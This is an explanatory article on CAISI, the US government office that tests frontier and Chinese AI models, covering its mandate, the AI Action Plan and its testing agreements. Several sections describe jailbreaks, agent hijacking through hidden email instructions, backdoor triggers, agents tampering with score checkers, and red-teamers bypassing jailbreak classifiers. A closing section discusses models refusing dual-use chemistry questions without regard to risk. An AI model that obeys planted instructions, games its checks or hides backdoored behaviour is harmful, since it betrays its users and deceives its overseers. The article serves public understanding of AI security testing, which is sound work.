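# CAISI's mandate to test frontier and Chinese AI models for national security risks

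## What CAISI is and how it tests a model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office that tests advanced AI models for national security risks. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's laboratory for measurement and technical standards. CAISI tests American models with their developers' agreement. It also tests Chinese models to assess how capable they are, how easily an attacker could misuse them, and how closely their answers follow the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its published evaluations of Chinese models use the old name.

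### Three names in three years

The Biden administration set up the office in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden AI Safety Institute to create new innovation centre* (2025) traced its origin to the first AI Safety Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in Britain in 2023. The institute's initial job was to devise measures that companies could use to test AI systems before launch, in line with an executive order by President Biden. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it.

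President Trump revoked Biden's policy in January 2025, and on 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI, dropping the word "safety" from its name. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Even so, FedScoop, which covers technology in the federal government, judged that the institute's primary role was more or less the same as before.

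The center's latest name follows from an executive order Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the rule covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, while older contracts and rules keep their wording. By the next day, NIST had changed the title of its general page on AI, online since 2017, to *Super intelligence* (2017). The center's new name was in use by 12 October at the latest, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

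As Stanciuc points out, "superintelligence" (SI) in the order means, for now, whatever US law already defines as AI. In most other writing about AI, the word means a system far beyond human ability. The new name by itself therefore does not change what the center tests, though the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

### Six tasks and no power to compel

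Lutnick's statement of June 2025 made CAISI the main point of contact in the US government for companies that want to test commercial AI systems or do research on them with federal help. Under that heading he gave it six tasks:

- write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
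- assess what American and "adversary" AI systems can do, how far foreign systems have spread, and how the international competition stands;
- look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a secret trigger sets off;
- work out test methods, and carry out tests, together with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office;
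- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

The wording of these tasks barely changed after the second renaming. The main differences on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are that it says "SI" instead of "AI" and refers to NIST staff in general, where Lutnick had named a particular NIST laboratory. The AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025, gave CAISI additional tasks.

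The list combines a technical job, measuring what Chinese models can do, with advocacy for American dominance of standards. An honest measurement may be unwelcome in Washington. An office that does both jobs has a stake in how Chinese models compare with American ones, so there is good reason to look closely at how it builds its comparisons.

None of the six tasks allows CAISI to demand a model from a company or block a release. The best-known AI product of its parent agency, NIST, is the AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, as the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026) notes. The White House's June 2026 executive order does not compel companies either. It only "asks for" a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

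*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), by Garance Burke of the Associated Press, contrasts CAISI with the federal road safety agency, which crashes vehicles into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. CAISI, which has $10 million a year, can publish findings and offer advice. It also has some indirect leverage through government purchasing. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed with the General Services Administration, the federal procurement agency, to support the evaluation of AI that agencies buy. A developer that wants nothing from the government can still decline testing.

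### What an evaluation can ask

"Testing a model" can mean several things, and CAISI has complained in a NIST publication that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Lutnick's list contains three separate questions: what a model can do, how easily someone can misuse it or turn it against its own user, and what it tells people and whether that is true.

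A model's ability, its resistance to misuse and its tendency to repeat government propaganda vary independently, so a single verdict that a model is "unsafe" or "behind" hides these differences. A very able model may resist nearly every attempt at misuse and still repeat a government's propaganda. A mediocre model may comply with any request, but if it gets the chemistry of a nerve agent wrong, its instructions are of little help to someone trying to make one. Most of the danger comes from models that combine ability with weak protection.

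### Capability: benchmarks and agents

A language model is a program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the program on enormous amounts of text. Nobody can yet determine everything a model can do by inspecting its weights, so evaluators give it tasks and count how many it completes.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If the tasks are to repair 100 faulty computer programs, a model that gets 62 of them to run correctly scores 62%. That figure is exact for those 100 programs, but most readers want to know how well the model repairs faulty programs in general. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST calls accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and the estimate for the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy." If the 100 programs are a random sample from a big pool, sampling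 error means the model's success rate on the whole pool could be anywhere from about 52% to 72%, so a rival that scored 66% might be no better. NIST suggests narrowing this uncertainty with generalized linear mixed models, a family of regressions that can separate an AI model's skill from the difficulty of particular questions, though they help only if the analyst specifies them correctly.

A model may also score well on a benchmark because it has memorized the answers. Developers gather training text from the internet, which can include a benchmark's questions and answers if they are online. Evaluators guard against this with held-out benchmarks, whose tasks they keep private. Outsiders therefore cannot inspect the tasks and have to take the evaluator's word that they are fair.

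CAISI issued a draft guide to automated benchmark testing in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains how to choose a goal and a benchmark, run the test, and report the result. It states that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation goal but are useful when an organization is short of time, expertise or resources.

Question-and-answer tests are poor at measuring skills that take many steps, such as hacking. To test these skills, evaluators run the model as an AI agent, connecting it to tools and letting it work through a task by itself. An agent told to break into a practice web server might scan the server, read the results, write attack code, run it, see it fail and try again. The score depends on the setup as well as the model. A capable model can fail if it is given too few steps or poor tools, so its score is usually closer to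 a lower bound on its ability than an upper bound. But an agent can also inflate its score by cheating, such as by finding the solution online or tampering with the program that checks its work. Cheating is common enough that CAISI has published a post about it on its research blog.

Even a sound score doesn't measure how much the model would help a human attacker. Suppose it answers 90% of a set of questions about growing viruses. A trained virologist hardly needs it, and a novice may be unable to carry out what it recommends. Researchers call the difference a model makes uplift, and they try to measure it directly. They might give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Such studies are slower and more expensive than benchmarks, and the methods are still unsettled. CAISI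 published a draft guide to them, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only on 24 November 2026, with comments open until February 2027.

### Misuse and subversion: safeguards, jailbreaks and hijacking

Developers use two kinds of safeguards to try to stop their models from helping with harmful requests. Safeguards in the model come from training it to decline, for example, when someone asks for a nerve agent recipe. Safeguards around the model are separate programs, such as a filter that checks each request and reply and blocks those about chemical weapons, whatever the model would have done.

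A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these defenses. The user might ask for the same recipe as a scene in a novel where a chemist teaches an apprentice the synthesis, and the model treats the request as fiction and supplies it. To test for this, evaluators compile a list of harmful requests, send each one first plainly and then inside known jailbreaks, and count the useful answers. One successful jailbreak proves that the defenses can be beaten, but a run of failures is much weaker evidence that they can't, since a more patient or inventive attacker may get through later.

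Users of a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can filter them, ban an account or repair a weakness after release. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own machines. One example is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Filters on Z.ai's servers do not affect downloaded copies, and Z.ai cannot recall them. Users can also train a copy further until it stops refusing requests. However, open weights make testing easier for CAISI, which can download a Chinese model and test it without asking the company for anything.

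Agent hijacking differs from a jailbreak in that the user is the victim rather than the attacker. For example, a user might ask an agent with access to their email to summarize the morning's messages. One message contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest password-reset link to an outside address, and the agent obeys. Attacks like this work because the user's request and the email's contents both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey.

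Evaluators measure hijacking by planting such instructions in simulated inboxes and documents and counting how often the agent carries them out. A low rate is evidence of security only if the agent can do the same task when its user asks, because an agent that can't find the reset link will fail the attacker's task and look secure.

Backdoors, which Lutnick's statement mentions, are harder still to test for. A model could write sound code for every request except those containing a certain phrase, where it would insert a flaw. An evaluator who does not know the phrase could run thousands of tests without seeing anything wrong, so a clean result is weak evidence that no backdoor exists.

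### What a model tells people

A chatbot asked what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989 may describe the killing of protesters, decline to discuss the subject, or give the Chinese government's version. The answer has little to do with how well the model writes code or resists jailbreaks, and it affects people who have no harmful purpose.

An evaluator can't score such an answer by running a test, as they can with a repaired program. They have to write down in advance which claims count as propaganda, ask questions that give the model a chance to repeat them, and have a person or another AI model judge each answer. A list of claims drawn only from Beijing's positions can reveal a lean toward Beijing, but not any other slant. A model may also answer the same question differently in Chinese and in English. The results can also depend on how the evaluator reaches the model, because a company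 can add censorship on its servers that a downloaded copy would lack.

In his statement, Lutnick raises the issue of influence only for adversaries' systems. The government uses procurement rules to address slant in the models that federal agencies buy. A July 2025 executive order, summarized by the House Science Committee, directs agency leaders to buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing information such as their own evaluations.

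## What the AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked of CAISI

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick set out CAISI's six tasks, the White House published *Winning the Race* (2025), better known as the AI Action Plan. It makes more than 90 policy recommendations for federal agencies and gives CAISI a longer list of tasks. Its clauses on testing mostly restate Lutnick's tasks. The main addition is a request that CAISI find out whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points.

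### Advice rather than orders

Dean Ball drafted most of the plan as an adviser in the White House science office. In Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he called it "more of a report" than an executive order. The plan contains no "shalls", and its recommendations stay within agencies' existing legal powers and budgets, so it gave CAISI no money or new authority. The introduction promises "near-term execution", but none of CAISI's tasks has a deadline.

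Ball told Statecraft that the parts of executive orders that agencies carry out are the ones with deadlines. The plan relies on softer pressure. Before publication, Ball sent each agency the recommendations that concerned it and asked for its approval. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, saw nearly the whole text because so many of the recommendations mention it, and so had agreed to the center's tasks in advance. If an agency still stalls, Ball's last resort is to call the White House chief of staff, which works only as long as someone in the White House still cares.

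AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector. AI developers are not required to follow it.

### Talking points and censorship

In a section of the plan called "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values", the White House asks the Commerce Department, acting through CAISI, to research whether frontier models from China follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". The clause names no partner agency for CAISI and does not mention weapons or cyberattacks.

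Talking points and censorship need different tests. An evaluator who counted only false claims would catch a model that repeats the talking point that the internment camps in Xinjiang are vocational schools, but would miss a model that censors by refusing to discuss Xinjiang. The White House left CAISI to decide which claims count as talking points, which languages to ask in, and whether to ask American models the same questions.

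The plan does not define "frontier" either. If the word means the best models in the world, a Chinese model that trails the American ones by several months might fall outside the clause. If it means the best models China has, the clause will always cover some Chinese models. CAISI evidently took the second view. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, presents the evaluation as a response to the plan even though CAISI had found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones. It is also unclear whether a Chinese open-weight model still counts as "from" China after an American company retrains it and sells it under its own name.

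The plan also recommends that NIST delete references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. Even so, this recommendation fits poorly with the request to CAISI, because NIST is supposed to drop misinformation as a general concern while CAISI, its own center, looks for misinformation from the Chinese government.

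### What "as appropriate" permits

Grammatically, "as appropriate" applies only to publishing, so the plan asks CAISI to study the models whether or not it publishes the results. The clause does not say who decides whether to publish. It could be CAISI's director, the commerce secretary or a White House official.

The plan also lists no grounds for withholding an evaluation. Some would be sound, such as the need to keep test questions private. But the phrase "as appropriate" would also let an official withhold an evaluation because it made a Chinese model look good or might upset a trade negotiation, without disclosing that the evaluation existed. Selective publication could mislead the public more than silence would. If CAISI tested ten models and released only the three worst results, every report could be accurate and still leave a false overall impression.

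In its September 2025 announcement, NIST overstated the clause, saying that the plan "directs" CAISI to do research and publish evaluations of frontier models from China. This turns a recommendation into an instruction and omits both "as appropriate" and the restriction to talking points and censorship. No other clause in the plan calls for CAISI to publish an evaluation. The comparisons of Chinese and American capabilities, which make up much of CAISI's published work, come from the national security clauses, and those do not mention publication. The 2026 halt in publication was therefore compatible with the plan's text.

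### National security risks in frontier models

Near the end of the plan, the White House warns that leading AI systems could soon create new national security risks through cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons. This is broader than Lutnick's "demonstrable risks" because it covers more kinds of weapon and allows for risks that nobody has demonstrated yet.

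The first of four recommendations is that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier systems "in partnership with" their developers, together with other, unnamed agencies that have expertise in cyber and CBRNE risks. The Department of Energy is the obvious partner for nuclear questions. The House Science Committee notes that it funds classified AI research for national security. CAISI would need such a partner because Lutnick's statement gives it the lead only on unclassified evaluations, and much of what an evaluator would need to know about nuclear weapons is secret.

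"In partnership" means that a developer can refuse. The recommendation also leaves CAISI and developers to negotiate whether it tests before or after release, and whether it gets a version without safeguards, which would show more of what the model can do. Here too, the plan sets no threshold for "frontier". Biden's revoked executive order had required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A numerical threshold goes out of date, but companies can use it to determine whether the rule applies to them.

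The White House wants to test American models partly to anticipate threats from China. It argues that because the United States leads in AI, the risks in American frontier models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. If an American model becomes able to plan a cyberattack on a power grid, officials can expect a Chinese model to reach the same level some months later and can use that time to strengthen the grid. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the plan by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Caleb Withers welcomed this reasoning because it makes testing useful beyond the model tested. The reasoning holds only while the American lead lasts, and only for abilities that appear in American models first. Tests of American models also reveal little about the safeguards on Chinese models, which their developers may build quite differently.

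The second recommendation is for CAISI to lead an evaluation of adversaries' AI systems with national security agencies, looking for security flaws, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" and comparing the systems with American AI. Nearly all of this work was also in Lutnick's statement. Ball told Statecraft that the plan was about 75% complete by late April 2025, before Lutnick's statement, so it is hard to tell which text was the source for the other.

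The AI Action Plan adds a focus on where these systems are used, asking CAISI to assess risks from their use "in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the American economy". Critical infrastructure means services such as electricity, water and hospitals. To assess a model's use there, CAISI has to find out who is using it, which is much harder than testing it in a laboratory. Download counts don't show whether a water utility runs the model or a student tried it once, and the plan gives CAISI no power to ask companies what they use. The plan also doesn't list the adversaries or define "malign" foreign influence.

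Third, the White House asks federal agencies to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers, naming NIST, CAISI, the Departments of Energy and Defense and the intelligence agencies. It mentions no salaries, numbers or special hiring powers, so these employers would compete with one another as well as with AI companies. Cara Labrador of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warned that ordinary hiring and security clearance take too long for an emergency and proposed a reserve corps of outside experts cleared in advance.

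The last recommendation is for CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions to build national security evaluations and keep them up to date. Updating matters because even a good test soon measures very little as models improve. The plan's biosecurity section repeats this recommendation word for word.

### Other tasks in the plan

IAPS counted 17 mentions of CAISI in the plan. Most of the remaining ones give it a supporting role in someone else's project.

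| Task | Who acts |
|---|---|
| Collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Intelligence agencies, Department of Energy, CAISI, National Security Council, White House science office |
| Write guidelines that help federal agencies test AI for their own purposes | NIST, including CAISI |
| Hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year | CAISI, for federal agencies and researchers |
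| Research how models work inside, how to control them and how to make them resist attack | The Pentagon's research agency DARPA leads, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation |
| Run a hackathon to find weaknesses in AI systems | Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, CAISI, National Science Foundation, universities |
| Help American developers protect their AI from hackers and insiders | Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, CAISI, intelligence agencies |
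| Set standards for high-security data centers | Department of Defense, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, NIST including CAISI |
| Share information about threats to AI security | Department of Homeland Security leads, with CAISI and the national cyber director |
| Publish a standard on AI assurance for intelligence agencies | Director of National Intelligence leads, in consultation with the Department of Defense and CAISI |
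| Prepare for AI failures and attacks | NIST, including CAISI, with AI and cybersecurity companies |

The first task directly concerns Chinese models. Oliver Guest of IAPS recalled that DeepSeek had surprised many policymakers, although some public sources had discussed the company's importance months earlier. Vivek Chilukuri, writing for CNAS, blamed the division of labor in Washington, where intelligence agencies study foreign developments, the Commerce Department studies domestic ones, and they rarely combine their analyses. CAISI, a Commerce office that tests both American and Chinese models, could help combine them. But the plan puts no single agency in charge of the task, and each of the five could reasonably wait for another to start.

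### Testing without regulation

In the plan's first section, on removing "red tape", the White House asks agencies to revise or repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI regulations when deciding whether to give it AI-related funds. It also calls for rigorous evaluations a few pages later.

The two positions are compatible because a voluntary test informs the government without restricting the developer. MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describing the combination as more oversight with "a hands-off approach to hard and fast regulations". Testing also helps the administration promote AI. According to the plan, unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense, so better measurement would allow wider use. Comparisons with Chinese models may also steer buyers to American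 products, including the open-weight models that the White House wants companies and researchers worldwide to adopt.

If CAISI discovers that an unreleased American model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, it can warn the developer and other agencies, but the plan gives it no way to delay the release. Carvao (2025) had already found Lutnick's language in June "somewhat contradictory", since he promised both to uphold national security standards and not to let standards limit innovators. Making the standards voluntary removes the contradiction, but safety then depends on the developer's willingness to follow them.

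Nonnecke's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* compares the evaluations that the plan calls for to approvals by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but this overstates their force. A company needs FDA approval to sell a new drug in the United States, whereas a developer can release a model without asking CAISI. The plan does leave one way to give test results more force, because it suggests that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. The FDA could, for example, use them to judge an AI tool that diagnoses cancer. This would only cover products in industries that already have a regulator, which mostly excludes general-purpose chatbots.

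### First readings

Policy groups that studied the plan in its first days generally liked the clauses on testing but worried about whether anyone would carry them out. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), from the Institute for Law and AI, put the national security evaluations first because, in Bullock's view, the White House had correctly identified cyber and CBRNE risks as possible in the near future. Bullock added that ensuring the government has the staff, expertise and legal authorities to guard against these risks should be a bipartisan priority. The plan addresses staff and expertise but supplies no new legal authorities, and Bullock expected its value to depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did.

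Researchers at IAPS welcomed CAISI's large role in the plan, since its survival had been in doubt until about six weeks earlier. But Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien pointed out that no law establishes the center, so a future administration could close it, and that it would need enough resources for its new work. Jenny Marron noted that the three executive orders Trump signed with the plan all promoted AI and left out the plan's security measures. Oscar Delaney, also at IAPS, objected that the plan calls for close scrutiny of adversaries' AI but little transparency from American developers, whose internal models may be ahead of anything China has. Those internal models are the most worth testing under the White House's "preview" argument.

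The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, also approved of the plan. Its *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) praised the close coordination with developers on cyber and weapons risks, and treated the spread of American open-weight models as a national security matter in itself. R Street expected the outcome to depend on "the rigor of our follow-through". CSET stressed that the plan only makes proposals, and that these are limited to tools the federal government already has, but it did not consider the near-term focus a weakness.

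Some of this approval came from groups whose ideas the White House had adopted. Americans for Responsible Innovation said so, and CSET suggested it as a reason for the warm reception in general. The doubts about follow-through deserve more weight because they came from people who wanted the plan to succeed. The same-day orders partly support these doubts. One of them took up the plan's demand for politically neutral AI in government purchasing, but no order addressed the clause on Chinese models in the same section. CAISI nevertheless published its DeepSeek evaluation ten weeks later. NIST has also said that CAISI's existing agreements with developers were renegotiated to reflect the plan.

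### Is agreement with a party line a security risk?

The plan puts Beijing's talking points under free speech and "malign foreign influence" under national security, although a chatbot that repeats those talking points could belong under either. NIST described DeepSeek's censorship and security flaws together as a possible risk to application developers, consumers and national security, though the two are different problems that call for different remedies.

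The national security argument starts from the White House's expectation that AI will profoundly affect how Americans learn, work and follow the news. Chinese open-weight models can run inside American tutoring apps and search tools under other names. If Beijing controls what those models tell people about Taiwan, it might weaken public support for defending the island without anyone noticing the source. This would affect national security only if people asked the models about Taiwan, the answers changed their minds, and that change affected policy. Counting talking points in a model's answers doesn't test any of these steps. The argument is much stronger where people base decisions directly on a model's answers, such as when a military analyst relies on a model to summarize foreign news and it leaves out clashes with the Chinese navy.

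Slanted answers from a Chinese model would be evidence of an influence operation only if the slant was deliberate. Withers, discussing ideological bias in general for CNAS, observed that a model's leanings often come from its training data and not from a deliberate choice by its developer. A Chinese model could likewise absorb the state media's positions simply because they fill so much Chinese-language text, and its users would get the same answers as if it had been steered on purpose.

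On the consumer view, a model that gives a pupil a false account of the Tiananmen Square killings is a defective product, whoever caused the defect. A company building a history tutor would want to know about the defect before choosing a model. Michael Depp of CNAS called the clause on talking points "a great first step" and wanted the government to support people who retrain Chinese models to remove the propaganda and censorship, which amounts to repairing the product. This view has the advantage of applying to every model equally. By NIST's count, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American ones, so the American ones repeated some too. But "defect" fits false statements of fact better than political opinions. A model can take Beijing's side on whether Taiwan should be part of China without getting a fact wrong.

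A model that refuses to discuss Xinjiang limits what its users can learn, which is the White House's stated concern. But the First Amendment restricts the American government, not Chinese companies, and it protects people who want to read foreign propaganda. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. CAISI forbids nothing by publishing a score, so the legal risk would begin only if officials used the score to keep a model from the public. Nonnecke warned of a related risk, that officials could use vague language about "ideology" in the plan's purchasing rules to shut out developers they dislike.

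For most people who use a Chinese model, its agreement with the party is best treated as a consumer matter. A programmer may never encounter the model's politics, but a pupil studying modern China will, and would benefit from a clear warning. That agreement becomes a security matter when officials rely on the answers, or when there is evidence that Beijing is steering them on a large scale. The category also affects who sees CAISI's results. A consumer warning is useless unless CAISI publishes it, but officials who treat the same finding as a national security matter can easily justify keeping it secret. The plan's phrase "as appropriate" allows CAISI to publish or withhold its results.

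## Voluntary testing of American frontier models

CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without asking anyone. The leading American models are mostly closed, so CAISI needs the developer's cooperation to test one before its release or without its safeguards. By May 2026 five American companies had agreed to cooperate, though no law required them to.

### Five agreements and a missing web page

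OpenAI and Anthropic were the first developers to sign testing agreements. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates these to August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. At the time, NIST said the planned evaluations would build on President Biden's executive order and on promises that leading developers had made to his administration. The agreements outlasted the order, but CAISI renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them "ongoing".

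On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more companies: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives no details of what had changed in the two older agreements. It reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Officials evidently see some of companies' internal models, which partly addresses Delaney's complaint that the AI Action Plan calls for little transparency about them.

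The figure of 40 appears to cover tests before and after release as well as other research, so one model could account for several evaluations. NIST did not break the total down by company or year, or disclose how many evaluations found a problem.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the three companies signed the day after reports that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted the administration to consider a mandatory review of models before release. A company that expects mandatory review has a reason to volunteer first. But agreements like these usually take longer than a day to negotiate, so the reports alone are unlikely to explain them.

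Anthropic's agreement with CAISI has remained in place despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' restrictions on autonomous weapons. While Anthropic and the Pentagon were still in court, CAISI confirmed that its work with the company was continuing.

Within a week, the Commerce Department removed its announcement of the new agreements from its website. Rozen reported for Reuters on 11 May that the link led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to questions. Two months later, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, still described the removal as unexplained. The removal probably does not mean that the agreements lapsed, since NIST has a copy of the announcement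 on its own website and two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that the center was still testing frontier models.

### What happens in a test

How much CAISI learns under an agreement depends on what the developer shares and when. The agreements allow testing both before and after release. If CAISI tests a model before release, the developer can fix a weakness before anyone exploits it. However, the model and its filters may change before launch, so the public may get a slightly different version from the one CAISI tested. Testing after release covers the finished product, but users are at risk until the developer fixes whatever the testers find.

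Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with some or all of the safeguards removed, because refusals hide what the model can do. Suppose a model refuses to answer 95 of 100 questions about making a virus more dangerous. The refusals don't show whether it could have answered correctly. If a version without safeguards answers 80 of the same questions correctly, the model has the knowledge, and only the safeguards keep it from the user.

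Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a range of model versions, from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it to increasingly strong defenses. Anthropic also gave them design documents, a record of known weaknesses and its detailed content rules, and showed them the scores its filters assigned to their messages. A criminal would have none of this, so some attacks that testers find may be beyond most criminals. But testers have limited time, and this help lets them find attacks in weeks that might take a patient attacker a year.

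Some tests are too sensitive for a company's ordinary servers. A question that checks whether a model knows a secret step in building a nuclear weapon could itself reveal that step. The agreements therefore support testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. However, company staff without security clearances may be unable to learn exactly what their model got right.

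In March 2026 NIST announced a collaboration with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, on ways to evaluate a model while protecting the information of both its developer and the owners of the test data. If this works, CAISI could test a company's model on private questions without showing the company the questions or taking a copy of the model.

After a test, CAISI reports its findings to the developer, who decides what to do about them. NIST calls the resulting product improvements "voluntary".

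The public sees little of this testing. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. Otherwise, readers mostly depend on what a developer chooses to put in a blog post or a system card, the document a company publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials would show their new framework for voluntary testing only to selected companies. Semafor, in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

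### The security flaws of 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a blog post about their work with government testers. Together, the posts are the fullest public account of what CAISI has found in American products.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, including on websites where the user is logged in. According to the post, CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built and then attacked the released version. It found two flaws that could, in certain circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

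The testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other defenses blocked their use. They got past those defenses by combining the flaws, which were traditional software vulnerabilities, with agent hijacking. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A team that knew only software security or only AI could easily have missed the attack because it depended on both.

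CAISI had early access but seems to have found these flaws only after the product was on sale, so a single test before launch might have missed them. Both companies concluded that ongoing work with the same testers uncovers more than one-off evaluations.

Anthropic's post is about its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters for detecting jailbreaks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked several versions of them before and after Anthropic released the models the classifiers protected, which included Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers bypassed the classifiers with methods such as planting misleading instructions in the text and disguising harmful requests. They also found universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests.

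Anthropic patched the weakness to planted instructions. It redesigned its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, to stop similar attacks as well as the one the testers had found. An automated system produced another jailbreak by improving a weak attack step by step. Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to strengthen its defenses when it published the post.

CAISI's share of the credit is unclear. Anthropic mostly refers to "government red-teamers" (testers who play the attacker) without separating the Americans from the British. OpenAI credits CAISI with finding the ChatGPT Agent flaws, and AISI with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI's own statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), is three paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for details.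 It ties the work to the AI Action Plan, although the collaboration was about a year old by then and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 two months before the plan appeared.

The companies also had an interest in looking open and responsible, and they chose which flaws to describe. OpenAI's account is still believable because the company admitted to an embarrassing flaw that could have let strangers take over a customer's session.

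### Chemical weapons and the measurement of uplift

The ChatGPT Agent flaws put the product's own users at risk. CAISI also tests whether models help their users hurt other people, which is harder to measure. On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published DualChem, a benchmark for one part of this problem. Scale AI developed it with CAISI under a research agreement announced in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as the subject.

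FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as a benchmark of 600 held-out questions in areas such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests, which models can recognize fairly easily. DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same process might produce a useful material or a dangerous one.

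Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Sampling error on 600 questions is about four percentage points either way, too small to explain the gap between the typical and best scores. The models' judgments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as possibly dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

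Most people who ask how to synthesize a protein have ordinary reasons, so answering most of these questions is not in itself a failing. The lack of any pattern in the refusals is more worrying, because refusals unrelated to risk will frustrate honest chemists and do little to prevent misuse.

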